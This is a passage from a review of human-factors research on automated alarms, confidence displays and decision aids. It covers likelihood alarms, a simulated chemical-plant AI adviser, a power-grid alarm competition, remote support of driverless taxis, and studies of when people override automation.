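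In the first experiment, the middle level sped up responses when the joystick task was easy and slowed them when it was hard. In the second, the three-level alert slowed responses only when the joystick task was hard and the alert was visual rather than spoken. A busy person may not have time to work out what an intermediate warning means. These results may not apply to every likelihood alarm, because the middle level reflected how close the other aircraft would come.

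More false alerts did not always make pilots perform worse in these experiments. The alarm in the second experiment gave more false alerts than the one in the first but missed fewer conflicts. Pilots using it detected conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task, perhaps because they had less need to watch the traffic display themselves. But about 70 percent of its alerts were real, and Wickens and Colcombe warned against assuming that the benefit would remain if most were false.

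Drivers can also be slower to take over when a car's explanations are unreliable, even if its takeover requests are justified. In the simulator study described earlier, the talking assistant was a small robot, and a third of the information it gave to half of the 30 drivers was wrong. Those drivers took 0.9 seconds longer to take over. At 130 km/h, the top speed limit in the experiment, a car travels about 33 metres in that time.

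According to *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, drivers declined only nine of 240 requests. Drivers with unreliable information declined more often than the others when the robot gave explanations only on demand, but not when it explained everything at once. Every driver met the on-demand robot second, so those drivers may have declined more because they had learned on the first drive that the information was unreliable, not because of how the robot explained things. Declining was also safe, since the car avoided the obstacle by itself.

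### Checking before acting

An operator who can check a warning doesn't have to simply obey or ignore it. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could call up an image showing whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals.

This option almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, most students checked them, and no student ignored more than 90 percent of them. As a result, students with the least reliable alarm made 98 percent of their decisions about alarms correctly. With an alarm that was right 90 percent of the time, students made only 87 percent of these decisions correctly, because they often acted without checking.

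The students readily risked a 10 percent chance of an unnecessary repair but avoided a 10 percent chance of missing a fault, though both errors lost them the same number of points. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't explain when they checked, because an alarm that is right 10 percent of the time leaves as much uncertainty as one that is right 90 percent of the time. People may thus be more cautious about low-confidence warnings than the experiments without checks suggest.

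This caution took time from other work. Among students whose alarms were real half the time or less, those who could check completed an average of about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. The 14 lost orders were worth about 21 points. With the least reliable alarm, there were about 42 alerts for every 100 containers, and only about four were real. Checking every alert instead of ignoring them all would gain about 17 points, so the checking was slightly wasteful under the experiment's rules. It would be well worth the time if a missed fault could cause a fire.

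Making the checks longer reduced checking only slightly in the third experiment, where 60 students had to examine two measurements, which took about 14 seconds. Giving people more to do had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to exchange coolant in several tanks. When only one alarm in ten was real, the 12 students in that group ignored most of the alarms, and three of them ignored more than 90 percent. When three in ten were real, checking was still the most common response.

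A likelihood alarm can help people decide what to check. In the earlier plant experiment with a three-stage alarm, some participants could examine the containers. Those with the binary alarm checked 92 percent of alerts. Those with the three-stage alarm checked 92 percent of warnings but only 37 percent of red alarms, and acted on the rest without checking. The two groups made similar numbers of errors, but the three-stage group completed more orders. This benefit may be fragile. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found no advantage over a binary alarm when checking was more costly.

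Drivers can often check a warning by looking through the windscreen. This takes far less than eight seconds, so they have good reason to look up even when a warning is probably false. But they cannot confirm or rule out a fault in the steering software by glancing at the road.

### How responses change with experience

People learn to ignore alarms even in short experiments. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the difference in how people responded to reliable and unreliable alarms grew from the first 13-minute block to the second. But when students could check whether an alarm was real, they ignored fewer alarms in the second block. Repeated false alerts do not inevitably lead people to ignore more of them, at least over half an hour, if people can quickly find out which ones are real.

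The students also learned much faster than most operators could. They saw 100 containers with feedback before the test and then learned the exact odds. A driver who gets one warning a week would need more than a year to see the 68 alerts that Wiczorek and colleagues showed in about 20 minutes. That driver may judge the warnings by one or two memorable events, and may never learn whether the car would have handled the situation without help.

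In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour During Highly-Automated Driving*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had six experienced drivers make a simulated 30-minute commute in an automated car on five consecutive weekdays. The drivers had their own devices and other belongings to occupy them, and quickly became engrossed in them. Drivers this absorbed might stop noticing a silent gauge well before false warnings had any effect.

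A companion paper, *Design Implications of Drivers’ Engagement with Secondary Activities During Highly-Automated Driving* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2017), reports that after an emergency handover on the last day, some drivers became more sceptical of the car while others trusted it more. One driver may conclude that the car cannot cope, and another that it will always ask for help in time. With only six people, the study cannot show which reaction is more common, or whether drivers would stop looking at a confidence gauge over months of use.

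### When is it sensible to ignore a warning?

Ignoring a warning is sensible when the warning is probably false, missing a real problem would do limited harm, and checking would take more time than it is worth. The low-likelihood engine alerts met these conditions under the experiment's scoring rules. Operators who ignore such warnings can spend the time on more useful work, so designers should not treat every unanswered warning as a failure of attention.

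Ignoring low-confidence warnings becomes dangerous when missing a real problem would cause serious harm, even if nearly every warning is false. Small chances also add up over many warnings. If 2 percent of 1,000 warnings are real, they include 20 real problems, while ten alarms of which 90 percent are real include only nine. Before deciding that operators may ignore warnings at a given level, a designer should work out how many of them will be real.

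A habit of ignoring warnings can also become dangerous when conditions change. If faults become about six times as common, the share of real alerts from the alarm Manzey and colleagues used rises from 10 to 50 percent. But the red light would look the same to an operator who had learned to ignore it when faults were rare. A likelihood display could show the change if its estimate took the new conditions into account.

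Manzey and colleagues recommend clear, binding orders on how to respond when operators cannot check an alarm and a miss would be disastrous. Pilots of commercial aircraft, for example, already have to follow the alerts of the collision avoidance system. The researchers also suggest automating the response when more than half of the alarms are real, since people would answer nearly all of them anyway. That makes sense for reworking a container, but not for braking a car hard in traffic, where each unnecessary response could cause a crash.

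## What is known from plant, grid and fleet control rooms?

Little research has tested uncertainty displays in control rooms by showing some operators a controller's confidence and hiding it from others. Most of the evidence comes from support tools that do several things at once, and from simulated grids in which the human supervisor is simulated too. The operator's task also differs from taking over a car. A driver has only seconds to act but can usually see what is wrong, whereas an operator often has several minutes but has to work out from screens which of many alarms matters and what to do about it.

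### Three faults in a formaldehyde plant

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 92 people ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and they trained for 30 to 45 minutes beforehand. The plant had 80 alarms. Each of the four groups of 23 people used a different interface.

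| Group | Alarm list | Procedures | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | On screen | Yes |

Everyone faced the same three faults in the same order. In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the operator had to set the nitrogen flow into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup and slow the methanol pump in the meantime to keep the pressure up. In the third, a cooling control failed, many alarms went off, and the reactor could overheat. Only a worker out in the plant could repair it, so the operator had to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes.

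The AI adviser looked for readings that did not fit together. If e₁ to eₙ are the readings, it calculated

conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)].

The numerator is how often the readings would occur together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how often they should occur together according to the adviser's model of the plant. Suppose automatic control is on 95 percent of the time and nitrogen flow is low 4 percent of the time. If unrelated, they would coincide 3.8 percent of the time. If the model's figure is only 0.5 percent, the ratio is 7.6 and its logarithm is positive, which the adviser treats as a sign of a possible fault. The adviser then checks which fault would explain the conflict, forecasts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and chooses the actions with the best expected result.

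The adviser therefore worked with probabilities, but operators saw only the name of the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps. During the second fault, the adviser first named the control valve as the cause, and it identified the failed nitrogen supply only when the problem was still there ten seconds later. A confidence display could have shown operators that both explanations were still possible.

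### How much sooner people acted

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compares the groups using the simulator's records of 87 participants. Reaction time is measured from the start of the fault until the operator switched the affected control from automatic to manual. Response time is measured from the same point until the operator made the main correction, such as switching to the backup supply. For the third fault, the researchers instead recorded how long the operator kept the cooling under control, up to 1,080 seconds, so longer is better. The table compares the two groups that had procedures on screen.

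| Fault | Measure | Without adviser | With adviser | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | Reaction time | 276 s | 107 s | Below 0.001 |
| Pressure control | Response time | 339 s | 259 s | 0.075 |
| Nitrogen supply | Reaction time | 267 s | 63 s | Below 0.001 |
| Nitrogen supply | Response time | 361 s | 155 s | Below 0.001 |
| Reactor cooling | Reaction time | 190 s | 117 s | 0.153 |
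| Reactor cooling | Time under control | 788 s | 680 s | 0.060 |

In the first two faults, people with the adviser took manual control about three minutes sooner than people without it. In the third and hardest fault, the adviser made no significant difference to either measure. People with it lost control of the cooling nearly two minutes earlier, but that could be chance.

Much of the gain probably came from earlier warning. Timing started at the fault, and the adviser could detect a fault before the first serious alarm, whereas the other group had to wait for an alarm and then find the right procedure. In most of the driving experiments, timing started when the car signalled the driver to take over. The plant results therefore show that people can use a longer lead time to act earlier, which is what matters for the plant, but not that they reacted faster once they knew about a problem.

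Acting sooner did not clearly prevent failures. The share of people who failed to control the plant did not differ significantly between these two groups in any of the faults. Amazu and colleagues report better "overall performance" with the adviser in the first two faults, but that score mostly repeats the speed result, because it ranks people by how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm. The second fault provides stronger evidence of a benefit, since the consequences for the plant, on a scale from safe to implosion, were better with the adviser (p = 0.004).

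Reaction times also varied widely between people. For the first fault, the standard deviation was 131 seconds with the adviser and 46 seconds without it. With the adviser, the standard deviation was larger than the average of 107 seconds, which suggests that most people acted very early and a few acted very late.

Colouring the alarms by priority did not significantly change reaction time for any fault. But during the alarm flood, people with coloured alarms kept the cooling under control for longer than people with white ones (p = 0.002), and fewer of them let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). The colours may have helped people choose what to deal with, which reaction time does not measure. The result for the temperature alarm is weak because the researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups.

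Participants with coloured alarms found the display more helpful for telling priorities apart during the alarm flood than those with white alarms did, with average ratings of 4.1 and 2.2 on a five-point scale.

### Advice that people missed, skipped or abandoned

Some of the slow reactions may have come from people who did not use the adviser. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that observers saw several participants miss a suggestion when it appeared in its corner of the support screen. Others started to follow the advice but accidentally skipped a crucial step, so they failed to fix the fault. Participants often forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion.

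Many operators preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures and ignored the adviser. Some turned to it only when they realised they had no time to work through a full procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the adviser. Often there was no real conflict, because the adviser's list was a shortened version of the procedure adapted to the situation.

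People also abandoned correct advice because they could not tell whether it was working. Tank pressure takes time to recover, and participants who saw no change sometimes decided the action had failed and tried something else, which could be wrong. A forecast such as "pressure should start to rise within two minutes" might have prevented this. It would also have let operators detect wrong advice, since pressure still falling after two minutes would be a reason to recheck it.

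These observations show how the adviser could fail, but not how often, because Amazu and colleagues do not count the cases. They recommend that an adviser hide its suggestions until asked, so that operators use their own judgement first. This might protect operators' skills, but it would remove much of the early warning that seems to have sped up their reactions. A designer could keep that warning by having the adviser announce the suspected fault at once and hide only the recommended steps.

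The adviser may have reduced people's understanding of the plant. During each fault, observers asked participants what was happening and what would happen next, and those with the adviser scored lower than those with only on-screen procedures. Participants' own ratings of their awareness did not differ significantly. The comparison is not quite fair, because observers asked the adviser group about the adviser's suggestions as well as the plant, and sometimes asked the first question as early as the second minute instead of around the sixth. Still, the adviser could plausibly have this effect, because people following a list of steps have less reason to work out why the pressure is falling.

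The adviser may also have made the work less demanding. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, measured the pupils of people with and without it, since pupils widen with mental effort. During critical alarms, pupils were smaller in the adviser group (p = 0.003), while pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. The p-value is probably too low, because the analysis appears to treat about 90 measurements from 41 people as independent. Lower effort could also mean either that people had the plant under control or that they had stopped trying to understand it.

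### What a test of uncertainty would need

The plant experiment tested alarm priority, on-screen procedures and decision support, but not uncertainty as a separate factor. The adviser gave people an earlier warning, a diagnosis, a list of consequences and a set of instructions, and any of these could have produced the result. To isolate the effect of showing confidence, researchers would have to give two groups the same advice at the same moment and show only one group the adviser's confidence in it. Some of the advice would also have to be wrong, because if it were always right, people would do best to follow it every time, and a confidence figure could only slow them down.

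The effect of showing predictions is a little easier to isolate than the effect of showing confidence. In one simulated power plant, people handled faults significantly faster when the display showed how readings had changed over time, with or without a prediction of where the readings were heading. The recent trend therefore seems to account for at least part of the benefit. An operator who can see a temperature climbing steadily can estimate where it is heading without help. A prediction should add more when several causes interact, or when an action takes some minutes to show its effect.

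Designers of diagnostic tools for nuclear plants have proposed a screen that lists several possible faults with a confidence for each, and shows the time left before the plant shuts itself down. The time left is close to lead time, so it would help an operator judge whether to wait for better evidence before acting.

### A grid controller that warns when it is unsure

Research on power grids has addressed the timing of warnings more directly. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) designed a competition in which software agents each ran a simulated grid. A power line that carries too much current for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnects, and its load moves to other lines. Those lines may then overload too, until some customers lose power. An agent can prevent this by switching lines, rearranging the connections at a substation or changing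 how much each power station produces.

Each agent also had to warn a human operator when it had low confidence in its actions, and identify which of three areas of the grid was in danger. Marot and colleagues gave the operator an attention budget to prevent agents from meeting this requirement by raising alarms all the time.

- The budget can hold at most 3 units.
- Each alarm costs 1 unit, and an agent without enough budget left cannot raise one.
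- While the agent is silent, the budget recovers at 1.5 units a day.

An agent with a full budget can raise three alarms in a row, but then has to wait 16 hours for each new one. An alarm about a minor overload in the morning may leave the agent unable to warn of a blackout in the evening.

An alarm counted only if it came more than 10 minutes and no more than an hour before the blackout. Marot and colleagues reasoned that a later alarm would leave an operator too little time to study the problem before acting, and that an earlier one would not be selective enough. They set the ideal lead time at 35 minutes.

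If no blackout occurred, the agent scored 100 points for its alarms, however many it had raised. If a blackout occurred without a well-timed alarm, it lost 200 points. If it had given a well-timed alarm t minutes before the blackout, its score was

100 × [1 − ((35 − t)/25)²] × F,

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. (The formula in the paper lacks the square, but the scores it reports fit only the squared version.) An alarm 35 minutes ahead in the right area scores 100, and one 20 minutes ahead scores 64. Naming the wrong area reduces these to 67 and 43. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest, so that an agent would not gain by letting the grid fail after a perfect warning.

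### What the two best agents did

The competition tested the agents on 24 simulated weeks. An automated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, at random times. The two best agents, Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each got through 16 of the weeks without a blackout.

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Blackouts | 8 | 8 |
| Blackouts with a well-timed alarm | 5 | 4 |
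| Average budget left | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of time with less than 1 unit left | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

There was less than one alarm a day, but nearly all the alarms came without a blackout in the next hour. The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day over about 132 simulated days, or roughly 80 alarms in total. If each of the five warned blackouts had one well-timed alarm, about one alarm in 17 was followed by a blackout within the window. For the second agent, it was about one in 26. In the simulated chemical plant described in the last section, people answered only about 16 percent of alarms when one in ten was real.

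Some of these alarms may have been useful anyway. If an agent warns of a dangerous overload and then clears it, the warning was not a false alarm in the usual sense, and an operator might have wanted to know. But an operator who checks each time and finds that the agent has already cleared the overload will learn to disregard the alarms, much as they would if the alarms were false.

The agents were also poor at locating the danger. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine well-timed alarms identified the right area. An operator who studies the wrong third of the grid for 20 minutes could be worse off than one given no location.

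The winner saved alarms by searching for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and raising an alarm only if it found none. The second agent relied more on rules that reacted to overloaded or disconnected lines, combined with a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be. It used up its alarm budget faster, and in one week it raised its last alarm 75 minutes before a blackout, which was too early to count, and had no budget left for another. In two other weeks, both agents' final alarms seem to have been well timed only by luck, because neither had enough budget left for a later one.

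Several blackouts followed the loss of a high-voltage line too quickly for an alarm to be useful. In these cases, a warning based on the grid's present state would always come too late, so the agent would have to warn, before a particular line was lost, that the grid could not survive losing it.

Marot and colleagues tested an alarm rule with two simpler controllers. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 test runs with a controller that took no action, but in only 10 with a more expert controller. When they added a simulation of what would happen if each vulnerable line failed, successes rose to 21 with the first controller and 13 with the second.

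The rule worked better with the worse controller because that controller's failures were easy to predict. If a line is overloaded and nobody acts, the grid will probably fail. An expert controller clears most overloads, so an overload is a much weaker sign that the grid will fail, and the remaining failures have more complicated causes. This is discouraging for uncertainty displays in general, because as a controller improves and needs help less often, it may also become harder to tell when to step in.

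### An operator made of three numbers

No human operator took part in the competition. The simulation represented the operator only through a budget for alarms, defined by its size, the amount each alarm used and the rate at which it recovered. Alarms changed nothing in the simulated grid because nobody was there to take over. The results therefore show how well software can time its warnings against a target the designers chose, but not whether people would respond in time or whether 35 minutes is the right amount of notice.

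The model also leaves out the cry-wolf effect. Every alarm uses one unit of the budget, useful or not, and the budget recovers fully after two quiet days. A real operator who had received 16 alarms without a blackout might be well rested and still ignore the seventeenth. Designers could add the effect by making a useless alarm use more of the budget than a useful one, or by lowering the chance of a response after each useless alarm. They would need data from real operators to choose the numbers.

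An alarm budget still has one advantage over a fixed confidence threshold. With a threshold, the number of alarms depends on how difficult the day is, and a storm could produce dozens. A budget limits the number, so the agent has to compare the present problem with those that may come later. But once the budget is used up, the agent cannot raise an alarm even if it predicts a blackout with full confidence, so a real control room would need an exception for emergencies.

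The European project AI4REALNET has since begun work on AI assistants for human operators in power grids, railways and air traffic. An evaluation with real operators in any of these settings could test whether low-confidence alarms help them intervene at better times.

### When many units ask at once

The attention budget is based on one agent and one operator. In a fleet, a few remote staff may support hundreds of vehicles, and each request takes up attention that other vehicles may need.

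In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that choice. The company said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a sudden rise in requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion in some places. Some of the requests may have been unnecessary, because the cars already had a sensible rule for dark lights. Asking for confirmation causes little trouble on a normal day, but the power cut made many cars uncertain at once.

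Requests can form a queue even when staff have enough time to answer them all, because they arrive unevenly. Take one remote worker who needs s minutes per request on average and is busy for a share ρ of the time. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes varies a lot, the standard formula for the average wait before the worker starts on a request is

wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ).

If a request takes one minute on average, the wait is one minute when the worker is busy half the time, four minutes at 80 percent and 19 minutes at 95 percent. A manager who cuts spare time to save money may therefore see delays change little at first and then rise suddenly.

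The formula stops working when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, because the queue then grows for as long as the surge lasts. In an invented example, ten workers can together answer ten requests a minute, and a fleet normally sends four. A power cut raises the fleet's requests to 16 a minute for half an hour. The queue grows by six a minute and reaches 180, so a request sent at the end of the surge waits 18 minutes. Once requests return to four a minute, the workers need another half hour to clear the queue.

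If the cars halved their requests during the power cut to eight a minute, the staff could keep up and most waits would be short. Removing unnecessary requests can help much more in a surge than on a normal day. Extra requests can also do much more harm in a surge, because stopped cars block other cars, which may then meet situations that raise their uncertainty and send requests of their own.

A separate attention budget for each car would not prevent this. If each of 500 cars may raise three alarms in a row, the fleet can send 1,500 without any car exceeding its budget. The fleet would need a shared budget, with requests ranked by how much lead time each car has left and how much harm a delay would do, as well as by the car's uncertainty. A car with 60 percent confidence stopped at the kerb can wait longer than one with 90 percent confidence stopped on a railway crossing. Staff could also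 answer one question for many cars at once, such as whether to treat every dark traffic light in a district as a four-way stop.

An interface can help with the choice. *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* describes an experiment in which 24 people monitored missions flown by several drones, each using two of four interfaces. One virtual-reality interface put a spotlight on the drone that mattered most at each moment and surrounded a drone with smoke when its estimated risk passed a threshold. Another showed the same scene without these cues, so the comparison isolates the effect of prediction much better than the formaldehyde experiment could. However, the two cues were not tested separately, and they serve different purposes. The smoke marks a drone in danger, while the spotlight shows the operator which drone to look at first. The spotlight is more useful in a surge,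 when smoke may surround dozens of drones.

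## Does showing confidence help people override a system when they should?

An operator who is looking at the right drone or tank still has to decide whether to overrule the automation. Researchers have mostly studied this choice using decision aids, software that recommends an action and leaves a person to carry it out. The experimenters know which advice was wrong, so they can count how often people correctly overrode the aid by rejecting its advice, which was not possible in most of the driving experiments.

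### Pilots and an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, or suddenly lose lift. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. It used a neural network, software that learns from examples. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other 15 saw a continually updated display of its confidence. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes this as a trend display, which showed both the current confidence level and how it had changed.

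The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy better, and they were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response was not working.

A single reliability figure gives operators the same reason to follow the aid on every approach, whereas a changing confidence figure can show them which advice to doubt.

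The reversals matter because a pilot whose first response is wrong may still have time for a second. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a loss of control, but they call for nearly opposite responses. In an invented example, a pilot has 30 seconds between the first sign of ice and a stall. The correct response takes 8 seconds to work, and the pilot takes 10 seconds to notice that a response is not working. The pilot therefore has to begin the first response within 30 − 10 − 8 = 12 seconds to have time to reverse it. A pilot who knows that the aid is unsure may watch more closely and notice after 5 seconds, which extends the limit to 17 seconds.

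Suppose the aid is right 70 percent of the time and there are only two possible responses. A pilot who always follows it and never switches to the other response will avoid 70 percent of the stalls. A pilot who switches in time when the aid is wrong could avoid nearly all of them, as long as the wrong response does not make the stall happen sooner. Acting early is therefore more useful when the action can be undone, which is not the case for a driver who swerves into an overtaking car. Waiting for a better reading also uses up the time needed to correct a mistake.

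People can also reverse too soon, as some operators in the formaldehyde plant did, and a low confidence figure could encourage this.

The pilots did not always use the display well. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* that a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. With two possible responses, this makes sense only if low-confidence advice is wrong more than half the time. If it is right 60 percent of the time, a pilot who always does the opposite will be wrong 60 percent of the time.

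The reversals, better first responses, or both could explain the lower number of stalls. The participants were also instructors, who could presumably handle the aircraft well once they had rejected the advice. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* found that wrong advice from an icing aid can leave pilots worse off than no aid. The next section covers such errors.

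### When confidence changes agreement but not accuracy

Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing confidence. In their study, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended the right vehicle 75 percent of the time. About half the students also saw how confident the aid was. It was right 90 percent of the time when "highly confident" and 60 percent of the time when "somewhat confident". After each mission, all the students learned whether the aid and their own decision had been correct.

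Students who saw the confidence level accepted 89 percent of correct advice and rejected 72 percent of wrong advice, compared with 88 percent and 73 percent for those who did not see it. Both groups took about 11 seconds to reach a correct decision. But the students who saw the confidence level did respond to it, as the table shows. The last row is an estimate from the group averages.

| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
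|---|---|---|
| Advice that was correct | 60% | 90% |
| Correct advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Missions decided correctly | 82% | 88% |

When the aid was less confident, students took longer and rejected more advice of both kinds. Researchers describe this as a change in bias, which is how readily people accept any advice, and not in sensitivity, which is how well they tell correct advice from wrong. They measure sensitivity as

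d′ = z(H) − z(A),

where H is the share of correct advice that people accept, A is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Average sensitivity was 1.98 with the confidence level and 1.99 without it.

The last row of the table shows that the students' judgement helped only when the advice was less confident. If they had accepted all the less confident advice, they would have been right 60 percent of the time, so their judgement added about 22 percentage points. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice, they would have been right 90 percent of the time, so their judgement lowered their accuracy by about 2 points. The best policy was to accept highly confident advice at once and check the rest. That would have raised overall accuracy by only about one point, but saved most of the ten seconds spent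 on each highly confident recommendation. People who used three-stage alarms in the simulated chemical plant saved time in a similar way by acting on red alarms without checking. The students had no other work to fill the time, so they had little reason to try this policy.

Showing how the aid had reached its advice helped more than showing its confidence. In half the missions, students could see which factors the aid had considered, such as rain, and how it had scored each vehicle. They then accepted 91 percent of correct advice instead of 86 percent and decided about a second faster. Even this information did not help them override the aid, as they rejected wrong advice at almost the same rate with it as without it (73 percent and 72 percent).

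In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss also found that confidence changed compliance. They showed 41 students a radar image for one second, followed by an aid's estimate that the chance of a hidden target was 75, 50 or 25 percent. The estimates matched how often a target was present. With clear images, students reported a target on about 77 percent of trials when the estimate was 75 percent, 52 percent when it was 50, and 34 percent when it was 25. They reported a target in 26 percent of empty images when the estimate was 25 percent, and in 63 percent when it was 75.

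Spain and Bliss interpreted these false alarms as a form of automation bias, in which people let the aid replace their own judgement, but they could also come from using the aid sensibly. Someone who knows that a target is probably there should accept weaker evidence for it, and will then make more false alarms among the few empty images. Accuracy is a better test, and the reported averages imply that students were right about 70 percent of the time when the aid gave a 75 or 25 percent chance of a target. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had ignored the image and always chosen the more likely answer. So they would have done better to follow the aid completely at the extremes and rely on their own eyes when it gave 50 percent, even though their responses already followed its estimates quite closely.

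The description of the aid also affected the students, even though both aids gave the same estimates. When the images were poor and the aid's estimate was 75 percent, students who had heard that the aid was highly advanced reported a target on 85 percent of trials, compared with 74 percent for those who had heard that it was obsolete.

Most experiments published in 2025 and 2026 found the same pattern. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), people diagnosed breast cancer with help from an AI system that was right about 80 percent of the time. When the system showed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer, but their performance did not change significantly. High confidence slightly reduced their performance (p = 0.020), perhaps because they checked less.

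*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of showing uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking the uncertainty of small pieces of the text was meant to prompt doubt, but it raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent. Agreement rose from 83 to 89 percent when the answer was correct and from 52 to 57 percent when it was wrong. There was no significant change in how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

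One recent result points the other way. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people decided whether to accept placements made by an AI partner. People whose partner hedged its messages were among the groups that made the best decisions, but also among those that rated the exchange least smooth. People whose partner sent generic messages accepted nearly every placement and rated the exchange smoothest. A hedge may have worked better than a percentage because it was in a message people had to read anyway, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

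### Time pressure and self-confidence

Recent experiments have usually studied displayed confidence and time pressure separately, so there is little direct evidence on whether a confidence display helps people who have only seconds to decide. The 25-second limit in the vehicle task put only mild pressure on students, who usually needed less than half of that time.

Time pressure can make wrong advice more harmful even without a confidence display. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had a time limit for half the images. The AI system improved their accuracy overall, but at a rate of about 7 percent they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong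 one after seeing its advice. Time pressure did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger because hurried experts moved further towards the system's estimate.

Experts relied less on the system if they had more experience or had been surer of their first estimates. Relying less on a system protects people from its bad advice but can also lead them to reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a person's own answer reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42 percent. Many people were evidently too sure of themselves, because they were right only about half the time even after seeing the AI system's answers, while the system was right about 76 percent of the time.

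A confidence display may also change how sure people feel about their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence an AI system displayed, and that some of this shift remained when they went back to working alone. Deciding whether to override depends on comparing the system's chances of being right with one's own, and this comparison becomes less informative if a high figure on the screen also makes operators surer of themselves. Immediate feedback on each decision weakened the effect, but drivers and plant operators seldom get such feedback.

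### Prompting people who rely too much

Some designers have tried using this comparison in software that warns people only when they seem to be relying on a machine that does worse than they would. The software monitors what people do, because their trust ratings can mislead. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that after an AI system made errors, people could report less trust in it and still rely on it almost as much.

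Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested such prompts with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants chose between automatic inspection and looking at the image themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time in good weather, but only 50 percent of the time once a thunderstorm began after the sixth checkpoint. Participants were told to expect about 75 percent accuracy from manual inspection, but in the storm they achieved more than 85 percent. An on-screen indicator always showed how reliable automatic inspection was.

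The software counted a choice as over-trust when someone picked automatic inspection although manual inspection was the better choice. It gave a cue the second time this happened within three checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes or the message "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group had only the indicator. The table shows averages for the 116 people who completed enough checkpoints.

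| Cue | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People with only the indicator did not significantly change how often they inspected by hand, even though they could see the storm, hear the thunder and read the lower reliability figure. Each of the four cues led people to inspect by hand significantly more often in the storm than in good weather. The written message had the largest effect, perhaps because it questioned the person's choice instead of signalling a general danger.

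The evidence on results is weaker. People with the written message had higher sensitivity in the storm than people with no cue (0.92 compared with 0.38). But the share of correct results did not differ significantly across the five groups, which had only 18 to 29 people each. Another 78 people did not finish in time, mostly because they steered the drone off course.

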